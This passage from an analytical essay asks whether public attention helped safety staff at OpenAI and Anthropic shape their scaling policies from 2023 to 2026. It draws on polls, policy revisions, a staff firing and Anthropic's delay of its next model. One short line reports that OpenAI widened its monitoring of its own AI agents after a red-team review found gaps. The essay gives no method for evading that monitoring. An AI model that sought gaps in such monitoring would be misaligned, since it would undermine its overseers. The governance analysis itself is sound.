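In May 2024, OpenAI faced two embarrassing stories about its treatment of staff. One was about a clause in the agreements that employees had to sign when they left. It allowed the company to take back shares they had already earned if they criticised OpenAI, or even if they acknowledged that the clause existed. Employees had been told that they would also lose the shares if they refused to sign.

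The news site Vox reported on these terms, and within days Altman wrote that he had not known about the clause and was "genuinely embarrassed". He also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that it was changing its paperwork, and that former employees could ask to have their agreements changed. These are the company's statements, and Kahn does not confirm what Altman knew.

This is a clearer case of publicity helping staff than anything known about scaling policies. The terms were in force, a journalist exposed them, and the company backed down. But nobody has described an employee using the Vox article to win an argument with a manager. Altman seems to have responded to the article itself, so public attention probably influenced the decision directly.

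The change may still have given safety staff more leverage later. In the earlier model, unhappy staff could do the company 4 units of harm, or 7 if the press took an interest in their resignations. An employee who would lose valuable shares by speaking out has a much weaker threat.

The other story was Leike's complaint about computing power and "shiny products". Altman and Brockman thanked him and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They said they would put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future models safe. They did not offer the missing computing power. OpenAI had already disbanded the team and reassigned its members, who numbered about 25. (Campbell's testimony, as Piedmont Exedra reported it, puts the end of the team in late 2024, but Kahn described it as disbanded that May.)

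Both complaints reached the public in the same month and concerned the same executives, but only the one about exit terms produced a concession. The obvious difference is how much OpenAI had to give up. It gave up little by dropping the clause, which it said it had never enforced, whereas a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 could have trained or run commercial models. Public attention alone might be enough to win a small concession but not a large one. But Leike and Sutskever had also just left, so the team had lost the people most likely to press its claim to the computing power. Two cases are too few to tell how much each difference mattered.

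### Did executives respond to the public directly?

Altman could judge what newspapers and governments thought without a safety team's help. Hao told Democracy Now! that he was "very strategic" and had sensed, before Donald Trump won the 2024 election, that the administration might change and he would need to win favour with a new one. She also recalled that OpenAI refused to speak to her for three years after she published a critical profile in 2020. Hao is a critic of the company, but both stories suggest that its leaders paid close attention to their reputation, which they protected after the profile by avoiding her.

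If executives respond directly to the public, they should be most generous where outsiders can see the result. Much of OpenAI's behaviour fits this prediction. In 2023, it announced a research team, a second team and a scaling policy, and promised a large amount of computing power, all of which journalists could report. The refusals the anonymous sources described were in budget decisions that journalists could not see.

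The framework's contents also fit this explanation. British officials had already recommended the main parts of a scaling policy, including preparations to pause, so executives could have ordered a policy based on those recommendations. The direct route easily explains why the framework survived a month in which prominent safety advocates lost their positions. It explains why OpenAI has a policy at all at least as well as leverage does.

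The 20% promise is harder to explain as an attempt to satisfy the public. A smaller figure, or none, would probably have been enough in July 2023, and critics could use the number to judge OpenAI. An executive might have chosen it to impress researchers the company hoped to hire, but it is at least as likely that Sutskever or Leike demanded it.

If the five sources are right, the team's access to computing power got worse after November 2023, which the direct route also can't explain. Public interest in OpenAI was certainly no lower by then, but the team had lost Sutskever. This part of OpenAI's history best fits the interaction account, because a public promise seems to have been less effective without a powerful insider to insist on it. However, the sources are anonymous, one of their colleagues remembered the sequence differently, and the evidence concerns only a research budget.

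### How much would a memo prove?

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance (an invented figure) that safety staff used the Bletchley summit to win a concession over OpenAI's framework. How much should a memo citing the summit change that estimate?

If staff did use the summit in this way, suppose there is a 60% chance that one of them wrote such a memo, since they might only have made the point in conversation. If they did not, suppose there is still a 10% chance, because a safety team might mention the summit even when executives had already agreed to everything. Finding the memo would then raise the probability that staff used the summit in this way from 50% to 60 ÷ (60 + 10), or about 86%.

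Finding no memo in a search of all of OpenAI's files would also change the probability that staff used the summit. The chance of finding none is 40% if they used it and 90% if they did not, so the probability would fall to 40 ÷ (40 + 90), or 31%.

The public has seen only a small part of the companies' files. If such a memo had a 5% chance of becoming public by now, the chance of seeing none would be 97% if staff used the summit and 99.5% if they did not. These chances are almost the same, so the absence of a public memo is very weak evidence that staff did not use the summit.

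| What the person learns | Chance if staff used the summit | Chance if they did not | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memo citing the summit exists | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| The complete files contain no such memo | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| No memo is public, though 20% would be by now | 88% | 98% | 47% |
| No memo is public, and only 5% would be by now | 97% | 99.5% | 49% |

The 86% figure depends heavily on how often people cited the summit for other reasons. In October 2023, OpenAI was preparing a public update for Bletchley, so half of all memos about safety policy might have mentioned it. A memo citing the summit would then raise the probability only to 55%. An exchange in which a manager first rejects a threshold and later accepts it "because of the summit" would be much stronger evidence. If the chance of finding such an exchange is 20% with leverage and 0.5% without, finding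 one would raise the probability to 98%.

The trial between Musk and Altman could have exposed a document showing that a manager resisted a safety rule until press coverage made refusal awkward. Lawyers produced emails, text messages and Brockman's private journal. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central dispute as whether either man could be trusted to put AI safety ahead of money and control. Musk's lawyers would therefore have had reason to show the jury such a document.

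But the case was about OpenAI's charitable mission, and SecurityWeek reported that the judge told lawyers beforehand that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Neither side had much reason to look for internal arguments about the Preparedness Framework. Until May 2024, former employees also risked losing their shares if they talked about such arguments. The chance that a memo would have become public is probably nearer 5% than 20%. If so, the absence of one lowers the probability by about one percentage point.

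Successful bargaining is also less likely to become public than failed bargaining. Because he had lost the argument and resigned, Leike wrote about the computing power his team had not received. A colleague who won a stricter threshold by mentioning the summit would probably have stayed at the company, and would have had little reason to embarrass the manager who gave in.

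## What happened when public attention fell and then rose again?

If public attention gave safety advocates leverage, scaling policies should have weakened as attention faded and become stricter when it returned. To test this fairly, we have to decide when attention was low before looking at the policies, because otherwise we could choose periods that fit the prediction.

### How far did attention fall?

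The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned, and YouGov (2023) recorded 43% that November. The figure fell to 36% by about the start of December 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. It was 37% in March 2025, but YouGov (2025) found it had returned to 43% by June. The lowest figure comes from a sample of 1,110 people, which gives a margin of error of about three points, so the ten-point fall is unlikely to be chance.

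Congress's interest in AI dipped too. *Policy and Governance*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI surged in 2023, fell in 2024 and rose to 102 in 2025. By 2025, however, industry supplied 37% of the witnesses, more than any other group, so more witnesses did not necessarily mean more pressure on companies.

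Other measures mostly kept rising. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that articles about AI risk grew from 0.31% of the *Wall Street Journal*'s output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022. The study is about share prices, so its count probably includes many articles about risks other than catastrophe. Stanford HAI counted 49 AI laws passed by American states in 2023 and 131 in 2024, and its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 150 for 2025. Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly grew slowly until 2025 and then slipped, according to Gallup (2026).

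| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (around 1 December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | – |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | Sharp rise | Fall | 102 | – |
| AI laws passed by US states | 49 | 131 | 150 | 109 by 1 July |
| Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly | Below 27% | Below 27% | 31% | 27% |

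The 2026 figure for state laws comes from Tech Policy Press's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), which counts laws slightly differently and reports 121 for the same months of 2025.

Attention to AI in general never collapsed. From 2024 to the spring of 2025, fewer Americans feared extinction from AI and Congress lost some interest, but newspapers and state legislatures did not lose interest. Political will to regulate is separate from public attention. The Trump administration and members of Congress tried to limit state AI laws, as Tech Policy Press reported, and that effort continued after public fear had risen again.

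Fear can also be widespread without being politically important. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) described a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. More than a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it as one of their top two issues. Executives face less pressure from voters who expect a disaster if those voters don't base their votes on it.

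### Looser rules and stronger safeguards

Anthropic first loosened its policy in October 2024, close to the low point in the polls. It dropped the sixfold safety margin in its tests and doubled the maximum interval between tests to six months. If a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself, the new policy required more testing, whereas the original had required level 3 safeguards. The 2023 policy had allowed Anthropic to relax its rules only in an "extreme emergency", but the new one allowed it to do so if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

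Other changes in the same revision were stricter. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records a new threshold for models that can speed up AI research, and a requirement to argue in writing that a model is far enough from every threshold. The company loosened the rest mainly for practical reasons. For example, it had found that testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests. It also admitted a few lapses, including one round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

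OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, removing persuasion from the list of catastrophic dangers and reducing its four risk ratings to two, high and critical. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it would have to announce the change and show that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Only 37% of Americans had feared extinction the month before, so the timing fits the idea that policies weaken as attention fades. But Anthropic had adopted a similar exception six months earlier, and since both exceptions are about competitors, stronger competition could explain them without any change in public attention.

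Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to activate its level 3 safeguards for the first time is harder to reconcile with fading attention. The company could no longer make a good case that its newest model added little to the risk of chemical or biological weapons, though it had no proof that the model was dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy and later led its revision, wrote nine months afterwards that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a controlled trial. A company looking for an excuse to avoid the safeguards could have treated such an ambiguous result as a pass.

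The safeguards also put a burden on Anthropic. It ran classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Staff had to build them into the product, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and get the companies that distribute Claude to run them too. Anthropic nevertheless described the burden as reasonable.

About a week before the activation, Anthropic made the level 3 security standard easier to meet. The old standard did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new one also dropped the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that a trick for getting past the safeguards was more likely than a theft to give many people dangerous help. Karnofsky later wrote that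 stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. So Anthropic kept its promise partly by redefining it, although the protection against misuse was new and substantial.

Anthropic, a company with committed safety advocates, had accepted a burden when few people were pressing for it, as the inside-only account predicts. But the attention of 2023 may have had some influence, because by 2025 Anthropic had made a public promise. Breaking it when a test finally mattered would have been embarrassing even with little public attention.

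### Dropping the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its RSP, which removed the implied commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. The company now has two lists of safeguards. It promises to maintain those on the first list, including the existing level 3 protections, whatever its competitors do. The second list contains recommendations for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights, and Anthropic no longer commits to meeting these recommendations alone.

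Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it could not make a strong public case for action. It also cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that one company could hardly meet the requirements for the most capable models alone. Anthropic said it had foreseen this last problem in 2023, but had hoped that by the time it arrived the world would see the dangers and governments would help. The original policy had therefore relied on political will growing, and when it didn't, Anthropic removed some of the policy's strictest parts.

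Karnofsky gave less weight to politics. He wrote that the revision was mainly about design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news. He had been arguing for the change since February 2025, between YouGov's two lowest readings. By the time Anthropic published the revision, public fear had probably risen again. As with the first policies in 2023, the date when work began may be better evidence of the cause than the publication date. But Karnofsky also wrote that things might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power, so his argument still depended on the political climate.

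Anthropic added its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 but dropped a promise in February 2026, when public attention was probably no lower. The burden on the company explains this difference better than attention does. The level 3 safeguards were manageable, but Karnofsky thought the next level would require either a pause, potentially for years, or restrictions on the business that amounted to much the same thing.

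In the earlier model, unhappy staff add 4 to the pressure on a lab to accept a measure, and the public attention of 2023 adds 8. Suppose attention added only 3 by 2025. The combined pressure of 7 would still protect a safeguard that placed a burden of 5 on the lab. The promise to pause had been a small burden while it applied only to distant models, but it was about to become a very large one. A pause lasting years might be a burden of 30, which is more than even the full pressure of 12 in 2023 could have secured. These numbers are invented, but they show why the loss of the pause is weak evidence that fading attention was the cause.

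Karnofsky also recalls doubting in 2023 that a company could protect its models from states if progress was fast. He supported requiring it anyway, partly because he assumed that companies knew what they could achieve and would object to anything they couldn't. Anthropic accepted demanding requirements for its most advanced future models but left most of the details for later. If nobody objected because the requirements seemed remote, the strictest parts of the first policy may have been promises that nobody expected to have to keep soon, rather than concessions that advocates won with the help of public attention.

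### A safety advocate led the loosening

Karnofsky had helped develop the idea of scaling policies, but he then spent a year trying to remove the best-known promise from the first one. The safety advocates were still at Anthropic and had not lost an argument, but at least one of the most senior had concluded that the promise was making the company less safe. This fits poorly with the picture of safety staff demanding strict rules and commercial colleagues resisting them.

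He mainly argued that if finding that a model had crossed a threshold would force Anthropic to stop work, everyone involved had a reason to find that it had not. He had felt pressure to make unreasonable judgements, though he did not think the company had made any. He also thought that staff worked harder towards ambitious goals they could reach than towards ones that seemed impossible. A company pausing alone, he thought, would look alarmist while its competitors moved ahead.

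A colleague focused on the business would have reached the same conclusion for different reasons, and Karnofsky has a financial interest in the company, so outsiders can't tell how much its commercial needs influenced his view of what was safe. Commercial pressure may also have shaped the facts he had to consider, since a pause is self-defeating only if competitors won't join it. Even so, the inside-only account predicted that policies would weaken when advocates left, and the interaction account predicted that they would weaken when advocates left or attention fell. Neither account predicted that advocates would weaken a policy because they had changed their minds about what worked.

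Critics felt that Anthropic had broken its word. Many people had understood the pause as binding, and the company had not corrected them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argued that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They thought that releasing such a model in breach of a promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, but that publishing a report that admits the risk and defends the release would probably not cause the same reaction. If they are right, public attention gives safety advocates more leverage when the company has made a clear promise.

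They also worried that competitors would copy the weaker promise without copying the new openness that came with it. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it grades itself on but does not promise to meet. Williams and Freund pointed out that the company still sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. They suggested easy promises it could have added, such as a minimum number of staff for the safety goals.

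They reacted negatively at first, but on balance came to prefer the new version. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy let it invoke the exception about competitors. They thought it was worse to keep a promise that nobody would honour than to admit its limits. Supporters of the old policy could reply that even a doubtful promise is useful to a safety team, which can quote it in an argument. The safety team lost that option when Anthropic dropped the promise before it had been tested.

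The new goals have had some effect. Anthropic planned to build its own method for finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons safeguards that would work at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do this. It finished in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. This supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get results, though a company that sets its own goals can choose ones it expects to reach.

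Later revisions to the policy were mixed. In April 2026, Anthropic stated more clearly that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports. In July, it stopped requiring that all staff with ordinary clearance receive the complete reports, and instead required that at least 200 employees receive them, because the company was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive. The others still get a version with minimal cuts. This change may slightly weaken the advocates, since employees can't object to a danger they don't know about. However, Anthropic had widened the channels for reporting breaches of the policy in February. Version 3.4, from July, was still the latest on Anthropic's website in early December.

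### What staff gained and lost in autumn 2026

None of the measures in the table covers the autumn of 2026, but attention had clearly returned by then and was aimed at particular companies. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November. They demanded a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

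Safety staff at OpenAI made progress and had setbacks in the same month. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* described in October 2026 how OpenAI widened its monitoring of its own AI agents after an outside review found gaps.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied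 that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

If the researchers' account is right, their case shows that staff who combine inside and outside pressure risk seeming disloyal. By OpenAI's account, the company enforced an ordinary rule about confidential information. Either way, other employees could become more careful about talking to outsiders. The review still led to better monitoring, so outside scrutiny brought about an improvement in the same weeks that the company lost three of its safety advocates.

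On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

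Six days later, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

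Anthropic paused nine months after it dropped its promise to do so. Public attention may not have caused the pause, although the order of events, with worried staff, then press coverage, then a concession, looks like leverage. A company can't plan the transfer of 100 people in six days, and Dario Amodei said that no incident had triggered the decision. He had published an essay earlier that autumn arguing that the industry should control its pace. On 19 October, Anthropic had also set itself a deadline of 15 January to produce a policy proposal on the speed of AI development, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported.

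The models had changed as well. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quoted the company as saying it had based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and not on its current ones. The policy that Anthropic replaced in February would probably have required safeguards it did not have once it crossed a threshold like this, so it would have had to pause or invoke the exception about competitors. The new policy let Anthropic decide how to respond, and it chose a delay of weeks.

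Better models, worried staff and outside criticism were all reasons for caution that November, so it's impossible to tell from the delay which of them mattered. The delay is evidence against the idea that removing a written promise determines what a company will do. Anthropic might have delayed sooner or for longer if it had kept the promise, but nobody can check that.

The delay may also have hurt Anthropic's business less than a pause usually would. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is a poor guide to the value of a decision, and investors may have been reacting to something else. But if public concern has made caution attractive to investors or customers, it can make safety measures easier for a company to adopt, as well as harder to refuse. Amodei proposed that lawmakers require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company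 uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic itself will try a wait of only 14 days.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, also contains unusually direct testimony about hiring. When candidates tell Amodei they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that once a few candidates had done so, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes had a similar effect. This is the kind of report from a recruiter that would support the hiring channel, but Amodei named no practice or company in the passage, and he has an interest in showing that Anthropic improves its competitors. His account would be more convincing if one of the companies that lost a candidate confirmed it.

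### When the law requires a framework

Since 2025, safety staff have had a source of leverage that does not depend on public attention. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all call on developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. According to Williams and Freund, the companies' own policies were a foundation for these rules. Karnofsky observed that politicians find it much easier to require what companies already do. So if public attention in 2023 helped produce the first company policies, it may have had a lasting effect by giving legislators something to copy.

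For the largest developers, this makes a framework hard to abandon even when press attention moves elsewhere. In California, a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes and explain any material change to it. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. A safety researcher at such a company can tell a manager that skipping a test would be illegal, which is a stronger argument than saying it would look bad. As with equal-opportunity law, some of the researcher's influence may come from interpreting vague requirements for executives who do not want to be found in violation.

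A law that makes published commitments enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. Lawyers will prefer general wording if missing a commitment could bring a penalty as well as embarrassment. Anthropic deals with its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes the RSP as voluntary, so it can set goals in the RSP without necessarily making them legal obligations. About eight weeks after the California law took effect, Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause. The timing is probably a coincidence, since Anthropic did not give the law as a reason and Karnofsky had started pressing for the change long before, but the law did not prevent the change.

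The frameworks required by law can still be weak. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that no government had come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain conditions. Public attention may therefore matter less for whether a policy exists but still matter for how strict it is. Amodei's November proposals would go further by requiring testing and audits, placing outside evaluators inside the companies, and limiting the use of AI to build its successors. Until a legislature adopts something similar, a safety team that wants to delay a model will have to win the argument inside the company.
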